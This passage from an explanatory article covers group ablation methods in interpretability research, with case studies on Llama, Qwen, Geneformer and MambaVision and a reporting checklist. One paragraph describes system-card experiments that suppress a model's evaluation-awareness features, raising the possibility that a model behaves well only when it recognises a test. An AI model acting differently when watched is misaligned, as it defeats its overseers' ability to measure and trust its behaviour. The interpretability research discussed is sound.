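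The vision-language study has a partial check of this kind. Removing the 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed only 2.4% of the answers about the colour in the picture, so the model could still answer questions. This is not decisive, since a damaged model might default to answering with the colour in the picture.

Laboratories also intervene on groups of features when they test new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measure how its behaviour changes in test scenarios. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers did this by steering, which pushes the model's activity along chosen directions, in this case those of features related to evaluation. If behaviour then gets worse, the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test, or any push of that size may make behaviour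 worse. Pushing equally hard along unrelated features can distinguish these explanations.

### More than one kind of ablation

Repeating a group ablation with a different replacement value tests whether the result depends on the choice of value. Bair and colleagues removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for school mathematics. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points when they used zeros as the replacement and by 36.3 points when they used averages. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points.

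*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed neurons from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by replacing their values with zeros, averages, or their values on an alternative input. With all three methods, removing the neurons selected for a domain harmed performance in that domain more than removing neurons selected for another. Replacement with values from alternative inputs did the most damage.

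Agreement between methods doesn't help much if the code removes the wrong thing. Huang found an existing program that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads. Its results correlated at only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

### When nothing breaks

If components are redundant, removing enough of the right ones together should destroy the behaviour. If no ablation has much effect, the components may be either redundant or irrelevant.

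Kendiukhov (2026) faced this problem with Geneformer, a model of gene activity, in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. Kendiukhov used Geneformer's attention patterns to predict which genes' activity changes when experimenters suppress another gene, and the predictions had an AUC of 0.704. Kendiukhov also ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well they recover known regulatory links between genes.

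| Heads ablated | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Kendiukhov describes this as "distributed redundancy", but also concludes that the top-ranked heads make no causal contribution to the predictions. The second explanation fits the results at least as well. Removing groups of top-ranked heads never did significant damage, and even removing the random heads lowered the AUC by only 0.007. Simple properties of each gene, such as its average activity, predicted the changes with an AUC of 0.895, and adding attention did not improve the predictions.

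The ablations were strong enough to affect the model. Removing top-ranked heads changed its outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. But the AUC may have been insensitive to these changes. Its baseline of 0.704 is also the AUC of the attention patterns in layer 13. If Kendiukhov computed the AUC from that layer's attention patterns, nothing later in the network could affect it. This would explain why it stayed at exactly 0.704 when Kendiukhov ablated every head in layer 14 or the MLPs of layers 13 to 15.

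A positive control, meaning an ablation that should break the behaviour if the method works, would help settle the matter. Kendiukhov acknowledges having no decisive one, but the MambaVision study includes one. Its researchers froze settings that Mamba blocks normally adjust to each input, and doing this in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. They then ran the same code on a small language model copying repeated random text, a task that needs those settings. Freezing either of two settings throughout the model removed more than 90% of the benefit from repetition, so the small effect on images was not due to a failure of the method.

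### Reporting a group ablation

A researcher who reports a group ablation can guard against these errors as follows:

1. Select the components on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. State how many there are, and check that the code removes only those components.
2. Report the intact score, each single effect, their sum and the joint effect, with uncertainties. Use the logit difference where possible, and give accuracy as well if it matters in practice.
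3. Jointly ablate at least 100 random sets with the same number of components in each layer. Report how many exceed the sum of their single effects by as much as the selected set does.
4. Disturb the selected components by the same amount without removing their information, and preserve any alignment between the disturbances.
5. Repeat the main comparison with a second replacement value and on a task that should not depend on the group.
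6. If nothing breaks, run a positive control. Without one, report that the ablation had no detectable effect, and leave open whether the components are redundant or irrelevant.
7. Call components redundant only if each helps with the task, each matters more once the others are gone, and the excess damage is larger than in the controls. To call one of them a backup, also show that its contribution grows after the ablation and that holding it at its intact output makes the damage worse.
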